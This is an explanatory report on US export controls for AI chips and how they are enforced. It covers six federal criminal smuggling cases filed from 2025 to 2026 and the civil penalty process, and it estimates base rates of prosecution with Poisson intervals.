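# How often the United States charges AI-chip smugglers and how heavily it fines exporters

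## AI-chip export rules and the agencies that enforce them

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and investigates breaches. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

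The Justice Department can bring criminal charges against someone who breaks these rules, and a conviction may lead to prison. BIS can impose a civil fine, known as an administrative penalty, without a criminal conviction. Criminal cases and administrative penalties follow different procedures and require different proof.

### Which chips need a licence

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and B200 are examples. The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), uses the term for high-performance chips used in applications from language processing to autonomous systems. These applications mostly multiply and add huge quantities of numbers, and the legal definition of a controlled chip depends on how fast the chip can do that.

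The regulations list controlled goods under code numbers, and AI chips fall under 3A090. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the upper tier of that entry covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions, multiplied by two (because each step counts as two operations) and by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 150 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

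A second test covers smaller chips with high computing power for their size. A chip meets it with a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuitry in square millimetres, so a chip that scores exactly 1,600 meets the test if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less. A lower tier of the same entry covers chips with middling scores and densities. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt from both tiers if they score below 4,800, which excludes most gaming hardware. The same tests apply to all the types of processor that BIS lists, including graphics, tensor and neural processors. Related entries cover servers and other computers that contain the chips.

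Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination and recipient. China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo. Macau is treated the same way. A company headquartered in one of these places needs a licence even for chips it installs elsewhere. The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States, covering both a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and a transfer between two parties within the same foreign country. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a destination or user without the required licence, usually through a third country.

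### How the rules have changed since 2022

Prosecutors have to show that a licence requirement applied on the day of the shipment, so the dates of the rules matter in every case.

BIS released the first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. It added to them with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed new restrictions on certain companies' AI chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The best known of these chips was the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay under the earlier thresholds.

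On 8 December 2025, however, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of some chips to approved customers in China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) put this policy into effect on 15 January 2026. For the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, subject to conditions that include independent testing in the United States. Chips qualify for this review only if they score below 21,000, which is more than four times the threshold at which controls begin. Exporters still need a licence, and shipping an H200 to China without one remains illegal.

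BIS (2026) announced the latest change on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send AI chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined score above 12 million, the total for 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the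 Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

### Who investigates and who prosecutes

The Office of Export Enforcement conducts BIS's investigations. Its special agents are sworn federal officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas and seize goods leaving the country. BIS's *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)* lists nine field offices, from Boston to San Jose, and agents in 15 FBI field offices. Agents also travel abroad for end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is at the location given in its paperwork. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations also pursue export cases.

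Agents can take their evidence to Justice Department lawyers for criminal charges, to BIS's own lawyers for civil charges, or to both. BIS has no power to start, conduct or settle a criminal case.

The US attorney in each of the country's 94 federal court districts ordinarily handles prosecutions there. But under the *National Security* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, an ECRA prosecution needs approval from the National Security Division in Washington. Prosecutors must also consult the division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section at a dozen points, including before an arrest, an indictment, a plea agreement or the dismissal of a charge. In an emergency, a US attorney may act without prior approval to stop an illegal export, for instance by having the goods seized at the port. This central control matters for forecasting the number of cases, because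 a change of priorities in one Washington office can affect every district at once.

In February 2023 the two departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the National Security Division and BIS led jointly. It began with 14 US attorneys' offices and within a year had announced charges in 14 cases, according to the law firm Pryor Cashman's *In the Strike Zone*. Those cases covered many kinds of sensitive technology, so the total does not show how often the government charges chip smugglers.

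### The criminal track

Prosecutors can formally begin a criminal case in two ways. They can file a criminal complaint, a sworn accusation that allows an arrest before a grand jury has acted. Or they can ask a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private, to vote for an indictment. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites AI-chip cases of both kinds, with a complaint of 1 August 2025 in the case over ALX Solutions, a California company, and an indictment of 13 November 2025 in the case over Janford Realtor, a Florida one. A case that begins with a complaint still needs an indictment before trial, unless the defendant waives the right to one and prosecutors file the charge themselves in a document called an information.

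A court can keep either document under seal, usually until the police make arrests, so the public may learn of a case long after it began. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas, one defendant's plea agreement is dated 10 October 2025. The Justice Department did not announce the operation until 8 December, so a count of chip cases made in November would have missed it.

After the arrest, the defendant either pleads guilty, often in return for concessions, or goes to trial before a jury. If the defendant pleads guilty or the jury convicts, a judge decides the sentence.

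To convict under ECRA, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "willfully". The Justice Department uses the definition from the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *Bryan v. United States*. Under that definition, the defendant must have known that the conduct was illegal, but need not have known which law or regulation it broke. An exporter who honestly misread the chip thresholds has committed no crime. False labels, invented customers and front companies are therefore valuable evidence for the prosecution, because they suggest that the exporter knew the shipment was illegal.

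In the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls, the maximum for an individual is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. The same maximum applies to attempts and conspiracies. Prosecutors often add charges under other statutes:

| Charge | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|
| Violating ECRA, or attempting or conspiring to do so | 20 years |
| Money laundering | 20 years |
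| Smuggling goods out of the United States | 10 years |
| Conspiracy under the general federal statute | 5 years |

A person convicted under ECRA also forfeits the goods and the proceeds. The Commerce Department may bar anyone convicted under ECRA, or of smuggling or general conspiracy, from exporting anything for up to ten years from the date of conviction.

### The civil track

BIS opens a contested civil case with a charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations, the facts behind them and the possible sanctions. BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* sets the steps that follow. The company or person charged has 30 days to answer, and any allegation the answer does not deny counts as admitted. If there is no answer, the judge must accept the facts as BIS alleges them. Either side may demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within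 the executive branch and is not bound by a court's rules of evidence. The judge recommends a decision, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS then has 30 days to affirm it, change it or set it aside. The regulations allow a year for the proceeding, though the judge can extend it.

A company can avoid all of this by settling, even before BIS has served a charging letter. In an early settlement, BIS drafts a proposed charging letter, the two sides sign an agreement, and the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement approves it and issues an order. Nobody can appeal or reopen the case afterwards. Since June 2022, BIS has made contested charging letters public when it files them, but it releases the papers from an early settlement only when the case is over. The public may therefore not learn of a large fine until the company has agreed to pay it.

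Civil cases differ from criminal ones mainly in what the government must prove. ECRA's civil clause does not contain the word "willfully," so for an ordinary unlicensed export, BIS needs to show only that the shipment required a licence and went without one. A careless company can therefore owe a large fine for a mistake that no prosecutor could charge. A few of the listed violations do require intent or knowledge, such as acting to evade the rules or dealing in goods while knowing that someone has exported them illegally.

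For each violation, BIS can impose a fine of up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $374,474, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). It usually rises with inflation each January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). BIS can also revoke licences and bar a company from exporting controlled goods, which may hurt a company that depends on foreign sales more than the fine would.

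BIS and the Justice Department often investigate the same conduct at the same time. A company may plead guilty in court and settle with BIS on the same day.

### What a base rate is

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of cases over a defined period. Forecasters use it as a starting point. If a commuter's train has run late on 6 of the last 60 working days, and the commuter knows nothing else about tomorrow, they should put the chance of a late train at about 10 percent. If heavy snow is forecast, they should adjust upward from 10 percent.

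How often the United States appears to charge AI-chip smugglers depends on what is counted. One scheme may produce a complaint, an indictment and a second indictment that adds new defendants, so a tally of documents would count it three times. Civil penalties need a separate base rate, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fines companies for exporting many kinds of goods, and AI chips account for few of the largest fines.

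## The criminal cases since 2025

Federal prosecutors have announced six cases over the diversion of AI chips. The first became public in August 2025, almost three years after the export controls began, and the sixth in October 2026. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a revised indictment in one of these cases that added a defendant.

Most of the facts below come from charging documents and the accompanying press releases, and are accusations that prosecutors had not yet proved when they published them. In the Houston case, however, one man and his company had pleaded guilty two months before the Justice Department announced the case.

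### Which prosecutions count

A prosecution counts here if the defendants allegedly diverted AI accelerators or servers containing them. Failed attempts also count, such as the Atlanta case, in which the defendants allegedly ordered 1,250 servers but never received any.

This definition excludes many cases about AI or semiconductors. It excludes thefts of AI trade secrets, which involve information rather than chips and which prosecutors charge under different statutes. It also excludes cases over chipmaking tools. Fortune (2026) describes one against Applied Materials, which shipped chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, but BIS handled that as a civil matter. Cadence Design Systems is a closer case because it admitted wrongdoing in a plea agreement with the Justice Department in July 2025, but it sells software for designing chips, not AI chips. The definition also excludes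 ordinary electronics, such as the microcontrollers (small, cheap chips that run common devices) that Fortune reports keep reaching Russia.

No known case from April to September 2026 fits the definition. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), a trade-press article on the October arrest, cites the New York case of about six months earlier as its most recent comparison. This is weak evidence of a gap, because the article also omits the Atlanta case, which came six days after the New York one. There could also be a sealed case from those months.

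### Los Angeles, August 2025: Geng and Yang

In the first case, prosecutors in the Central District of California accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, of using ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, to export GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips) to China without a licence. Both are charged with violating ECRA, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) dates the arrests to 2 August 2025 and the announcement to 5 August.

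The alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, almost the entire time the controls had been in force. According to the complaint, the pair founded ALX Solutions shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chips.

Prosecutors rely on a mismatch between the shipping papers and the payments. ALX Solutions sent a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. It received no payment from them, but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, one of which sent $1 million in January 2024. Prosecutors also say the December 2024 shipment was falsely labelled and contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China.

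The payments suggest where the chips went, but they do not show that Geng and Yang knew the exports were illegal, which prosecutors must prove under ECRA. As evidence of that knowledge, prosecutors cite messages on the defendants' phones about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US export laws.

The Justice Department quoted a description of the chip as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market" but did not name it or its maker. investingLive (2025) identifies Nvidia's H100 as one of the models. Prosecutors put the value at "tens of millions of dollars" for the whole period and did not publish a calculation.

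### Tampa, November 2025: Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen

In the second case, federal agents arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California on 19 November 2025. The Justice Department announced the arrests the next day in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Hon Ning Ho, 34, and Jing Chen, 45, lived in Tampa, in the Middle District of Florida, where prosecutors brought the case. Cham Li, 38, lived in San Leandro, California, and Brian Raymond, 46, in Huntsville, Alabama. Ho and Raymond are US citizens. Li and Chen are Chinese nationals, and Chen was in the United States on a student visa.

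Ho and Li controlled a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which never handled a property deal. Prosecutors say the group used it as a front to buy GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Raymond allegedly supplied Nvidia GPUs through an electronics company in Alabama. The alleged conspiracy lasted from September 2023 to November 2025, though the first export in the indictment took place in October 2024 at the earliest.

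The indictment covers four exports. Two allegedly succeeded, taking 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

All four defendants face one count of conspiring to violate ECRA and one of conspiring to launder money, as well as counts for particular exports and payments:

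| Defendant | ECRA violations | Smuggling | Money laundering | Total with the two conspiracy counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | 4 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Raymond | 2 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Li | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Chen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The only sum in the announcement is the $3.89 million or more that the conspirators allegedly received in wire transfers from China. Prosecutors say the transfers funded the whole scheme, including the two exports that failed, so dividing the sum by the 400 A100s would not give the price of each chip.

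### Houston, December 2025: Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors in the Southern District of Texas announced the third case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said he would allow some chip sales to China. Part of the conduct has been admitted, and the rest is alleged.

Alan Hao Hsu, 43, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

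The Wire China used court papers to work out what the $160 million consists of. In his plea agreement, Hsu said he had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs for about that sum from the computer maker Lenovo. The first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. A courier took them from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

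The next order was for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, for $55.6 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the user would be an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025, and Hsu switched to a network of warehouses around New York.

The $160 million therefore covers the chips Hsu ordered, including some that never left the country. In a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*, BIS special agent Fox (2025) puts the Houston company's purchases from one US technology company at $60 million or more. Neither sum is the value of the chips that reached China. The Wire China found no sign in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the smuggling, and Lenovo says Hsu lied about the buyer.

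Two men have pleaded not guilty, so the claims against them are still allegations. Fanyue Gong, 43, is a Chinese citizen who owns a technology company in Brooklyn. Another BIS agent, O'Neill (2025), accuses Gong in *Criminal Complaint* of hiring "engineers", supposedly to test and inspect goods in the warehouses but really to cover Nvidia's name with labels for "SANDKYAN", which investigators believe is a fake company. The export papers then described the GPUs as adapters or contactor controllers. One of the engineers told agents that he had done this work four or five times and that Gong never explained its purpose.

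Benlin Yuan, 58, a Canadian citizen, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. Fox dates Yuan's part in the conspiracy from about 21 May 2025. By then agents had removed a batch of GPUs from a New Jersey warehouse, and the intended recipients believed someone had stolen it. Yuan allegedly helped send employees to inspect the chips before the recipients paid $1 million to get them back, and then helped invent a story to persuade BIS to release them. The government kept these chips, but Yuan also allegedly oversaw the storage of a separate batch that did leave the country, and told an employee not to attach fake labels to it because they could cause problems.

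Prosecutors accused Yuan of conspiring to violate ECRA and Gong of conspiring to smuggle goods. The smuggling statute applies to anyone who exports goods "fraudulently or knowingly" against US law, while an ECRA conviction requires a willful violation. The Justice Department said Gong faced up to 10 years in prison, although prosecutors in New York later listed a maximum of five years for the same kind of conspiracy.

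Fox also lists the products in the scheme and the export-control entry for each. H100s, H200s and boards carrying eight A100s come under 4A090, which covers computers that contain advanced chips. A single A100 comes under 3A090, and certain Super Micro servers fitted with A100 boards come under 5A002, which covers equipment that uses encryption. Exporting any of them to China or Hong Kong required a licence throughout the period.

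Prosecutors filed separate complaints against Gong and Yuan after Hsu had entered his plea, but the three prosecutions form one case because the same Hong Kong logistics company was allegedly behind all three men's work. The Wire China names the company as Fortune Global and connects it to a Shenzhen company called Shengda. Both agents say the logistics company's smuggling began by November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first purchase. Other people may also have supplied it, since The Wire China reports that pallets bound for the New Jersey warehouse twice came from a seller in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu.

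### New York, March and December 2026: the Super Micro servers

The largest case by value began in the Southern District of New York on 19 March 2026, the date given by The American Bazaar. Prosecutors accused three people, two senior employees of a US server manufacturer and an outside broker, of diverting the company's servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. CNN's Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs.

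Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang, 53, was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei Sun, 44, was the broker, whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw is a US citizen, and Chang and Sun are citizens of Taiwan. The indictment charged all three with conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

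Prosecutors describe the scheme as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region.
3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

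The defendants and Company-1 allegedly gave the manufacturer false documents to get the orders approved. They also allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, in warehouses where the real ones were supposed to be. The manufacturer's auditors inspected one such warehouse in August 2025. The defendants later reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. In this account, the manufacturer was a target of the deception, and prosecutors did not charge it.

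Prosecutors in this case say Company-1 paid the manufacturer roughly $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department put a value on the diverted servers only for the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. News reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. Scannell writes that the defendants diverted that amount, and The American Bazaar writes that they smuggled at least that much.

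If the allegations are right, the servers that Company-1 sent on to China were worth between $510 million and $2.5 billion. The scheme allegedly ran for much longer than the period the $510 million figure covers, so that figure is not an estimate of the total.

On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an indictment that adds Shuwei Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, and charges him alongside Liaw and Chang. Sun is not a defendant in this indictment. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports the same three conspiracy counts against each man and puts the number of servers at more than 1,000.

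Shao allegedly worked for Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Prosecutors say he financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). He also used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Oreskovic writes that US law enforcement appears never to have officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling before. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement.

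Neither Oreskovic nor The Korea Times identifies Megaspeed as Company-1, so the $2.5 billion should not be read as Megaspeed's purchases. The US attorney in Manhattan also said some of Megaspeed's customers have ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors do not need to prove those ties to win a conviction, because exporting these servers to any buyer in China requires a licence.

### Atlanta, March 2026: Zheng, Kelly and English

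Six days after the first New York announcement, prosecutors in the Northern District of Georgia described a scheme in which the defendants never obtained a chip. The defendants are Tommy Shad English, 53, of Atlanta; Stanley Yi Zheng, 56, of Hong Kong; and Matthew Kelly, 49, of Hopewell Junction, New York. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*, they conspired to smuggle and to violate export controls. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* refers to an indictment, but the Justice Department says prosecutors used criminal complaints, dated 20 March 2026.

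The three men allegedly began working together in about May 2023. That October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a computer hardware company in California, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. The chip's maker then could not verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that deal also failed.

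CRN links the case to Super Micro servers and quotes Nvidia as saying the men "did not receive GPUs from us". Prosecutors did not name the chip model in their announcement.

Since no servers moved, the case depends on what the defendants intended, and prosecutors quote heavily from their messages. When Kelly wrote in June 2023 that the seller wanted more details about English's company, English answered, "I fake these weeks ago." The next month Zheng discussed what the chips would sell for in China. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to recruit partners that mentioned customers in China and called China "a banned country for distribution". Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because they would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence that Kelly and Zheng knew the plan was illegal.

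The $170 million is the price of a 750-server order that the seller never filled. That price includes 150 servers without the controlled chip, and prosecutors did not give a separate price for the other 600.

### Los Angeles, October 2026: Lui

The sixth case was again in the Central District of California. A grand jury indicted Greg Lui, 38, of San Gabriel, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him on 1 October. Prosecutors accused him of smuggling servers with US-made GPUs to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The three counts are conspiracy to violate ECRA and its regulations, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

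Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a technology company in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes allegations that Lui and others used the company in 2023 and 2024 to buy controlled servers and gave the manufacturers false papers about who would use them. The servers allegedly went first to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, where they needed no licence at the time, and then on to China.

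Prosecutors allege that in one transaction, in January 2024, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and arranged with a co-conspirator to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that the servers contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China. In March a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The email is unusually direct evidence of where the servers went, although Lui did not write it.

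The servers that Lui allegedly smuggled were worth more than $300 million. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies involved in the shipments. The $176 million is revenue from those two customers, so it should not be added to the value of the servers. Kovar notes that the Justice Department did not say who made the servers.

An FBI official said in the Justice Department's announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". The transaction MyNewsLA describes involves only a buyer based in China, so the remark is not good evidence that the state was the customer.

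### The cases side by side

Chips allegedly passed through Malaysia in four of the six cases (both Los Angeles cases, Tampa and Houston). Singapore was on the route in three of those, and Thailand was a stop in the Tampa case and the supposed destination in the Atlanta case. When these shipments took place, the first leg usually needed no licence, so smugglers had to deceive sellers and officials only about where the chips would end up. Under the November 2026 rule, the first leg generally needs a licence too.

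Hao Global is the only company among the defendants. The other companies in the table are the manufacturer in the New York case and companies that defendants allegedly used or bought goods for. Adding the values would not give a meaningful total, because some are for goods that reached China, some are for orders, and one is for money received.

| Announced | District | Individuals charged | Companies | Value | What the value measures |
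|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Central California (Los Angeles) | Geng, Yang | ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Chips allegedly exported to China |
| 20 November 2025 | Middle Florida (Tampa) | Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | Janford Realtor | Over $3.89 million | Wire transfers allegedly received from China |
| 8 December 2025 | Southern Texas (Houston) | Hsu, Yuan, Gong | Hao Global (pleaded guilty) | At least $160 million | Chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export; admitted |
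| 19 March 2026; new indictment 8 December 2026 | Southern New York (Manhattan) | Liaw, Chang, Sun; Shao added in December | Super Micro (manufacturer), Company-1, Megaspeed | About $2.5 billion | Servers that Company-1 bought, whether or not they reached China |
| | | | | At least $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted to China from late April to mid-May 2025 |
| 25 March 2026 | Northern Georgia (Atlanta) | Zheng, Kelly, English | Two unnamed Thai companies | About $170 million | One order that the seller never filled, including 150 servers without the controlled chip |
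| 1 October 2026 | Central California (Los Angeles) | Lui | Earthmade Computer | Over $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled to China |

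## Counting cases and defendants

The six cases have 17 individual defendants and one corporate defendant, Hao Global. Prosecutors announced charges against nine of the individuals in 2025 and eight in 2026. They announced three new cases in each year.

Other counts of the same prosecutions reach different totals, depending on the unit and the starting date.

### What to count

Press releases are a poor guide to the number of people charged. The Justice Department announced three defendants in the New York case in March 2026 and three in December, but only Shao was new, so the case has four defendants, not six. Counting only the people in the December indictment would miss Sun, who had pleaded guilty in November, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

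The Houston prosecutions could count as more than one case. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that Gong and Yuan allegedly also conspired "independently" with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Counting Hsu, Gong and Yuan as three separate cases would raise the total from six to eight, although the logistics company allegedly links them.

Counting only indictments would have left out the Atlanta case for at least two months. Prosecutors began it with complaints in March 2026, and in May the government still had until June to decide on formal charges, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

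A worldwide count would be larger than the American total, which excludes cases such as one in Keelung, Taiwan. Prosecutors there indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of the servers allegedly entered China, according to EconoTimes.

Counting cases by filing date instead of announcement date would not move any of them to a different calendar year. In five of the six cases, the announcement came within a week of the charging document. In New York, for example, prosecutors filed the first indictment on 17 March 2026 and the court unsealed it two days later, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). In the sixth, in Houston, Hsu signed a plea agreement 59 days before the case became public. The count for the most recent months may still rise as courts unseal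 cases.

### Why two press tallies differ

Two news outlets published totals shortly before prosecutors announced the charges against Shao. On 29 November 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counted 11 people in four cases since November 2025. Two days later, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five cases.

Dennis's descriptions of the four cases show that the eleven are the four people in the Tampa case, three in Houston, three in New York, and Lui. The count excludes Hao Global. It also excludes Geng and Yang, because prosecutors charged them before November 2025. Zheng, Kelly and English are missing too, although prosecutors charged them within Dennis's period. Adding these three gives 14 people in five cases.

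EconoTimes did not list its 14 defendants or identify all five cases. If it took five of the six cases and counted everyone charged in them by then, only two combinations give 14:

| Case | People | Dennis | EconoTimes, if it left out Geng and Yang | EconoTimes, if it left out Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2025 | Geng, Yang | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tampa | Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | 4 | 4 | 4 |
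| Houston | Hsu, Yuan, Gong | 3 | 3 | 4, with Hao Global |
| New York | Liaw, Chang, Sun (and Shao from 8 December 2026) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Atlanta | Zheng, Kelly, English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | Lui | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

EconoTimes more likely left out Geng and Yang, because that would give a complete list of the people charged since November 2025, and the article mentions only one Los Angeles case. Either way, the count differs from the full total of 17 because of one missing case, the treatment of Hao Global and the later addition of Shao.

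### Cases per year

The yearly rate of cases depends on the period, or window, over which they are counted. Six cases in the about 16 months from the first announcement, in August 2025, to early December 2026 is 4.5 a year. Counting from October 2022, when the export controls began, gives six cases in 50 months, or only about 1.4 a year.

The higher rate is biased because its window starts on the day of the first case and includes that case. A count made this way always includes at least one case, however rare cases are, so the estimate tends to be too high. Counting only the later cases corrects this and gives five in 16 months, or 3.75 a year.

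The lower rate also has a problem, because it averages the recent period with 34 months in which prosecutors announced no cases. Some delay was inevitable, since smugglers had to break the new rules before anyone could investigate them. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop.

A constant rate fits the full 50 months badly. If the six cases were equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance that all six would fall in the last 16 months is (16/50)⁶, or about 1 in 900. The rate almost certainly rose, so 1.4 cases a year understates recent enforcement.

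To avoid the bias of starting the count at the first case, one can start from an independent date, such as January 2025, when the Trump administration took office. Six cases in the roughly 23 months since then is 3.1 a year, though that period includes seven months before the first announcement.

### How uncertain the rate is

Six is a small number, and chance could easily have made it four or nine. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events in a period is m, the model gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them as

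e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

If the true rate were 4.5 cases a year, prosecutors would announce six cases in 16 months on average. The probability of exactly six would be only 16 percent, compared with 13 percent for exactly four and 10 percent for exactly eight.

In practice the true rate is unknown, but one can find the rates that would make the actual count of six cases in 16 months very surprising. At 1.7 cases a year, there would be about a 2.5 percent chance of six or more cases in that time. At 9.8 a year, there would be about a 2.5 percent chance of six or fewer. The rates between those two form a 95 percent interval. If the model is right, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

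| Window, up to early December 2026 | Cases | Cases per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first case, August 2025 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.7 to 9.8 |
| From the first case, but not counting it | 5 | 3.75 | 1.2 to 8.8 |
| From January 2025 | 6 | 3.1 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| From the start of the controls, October 2022 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 3.1 |

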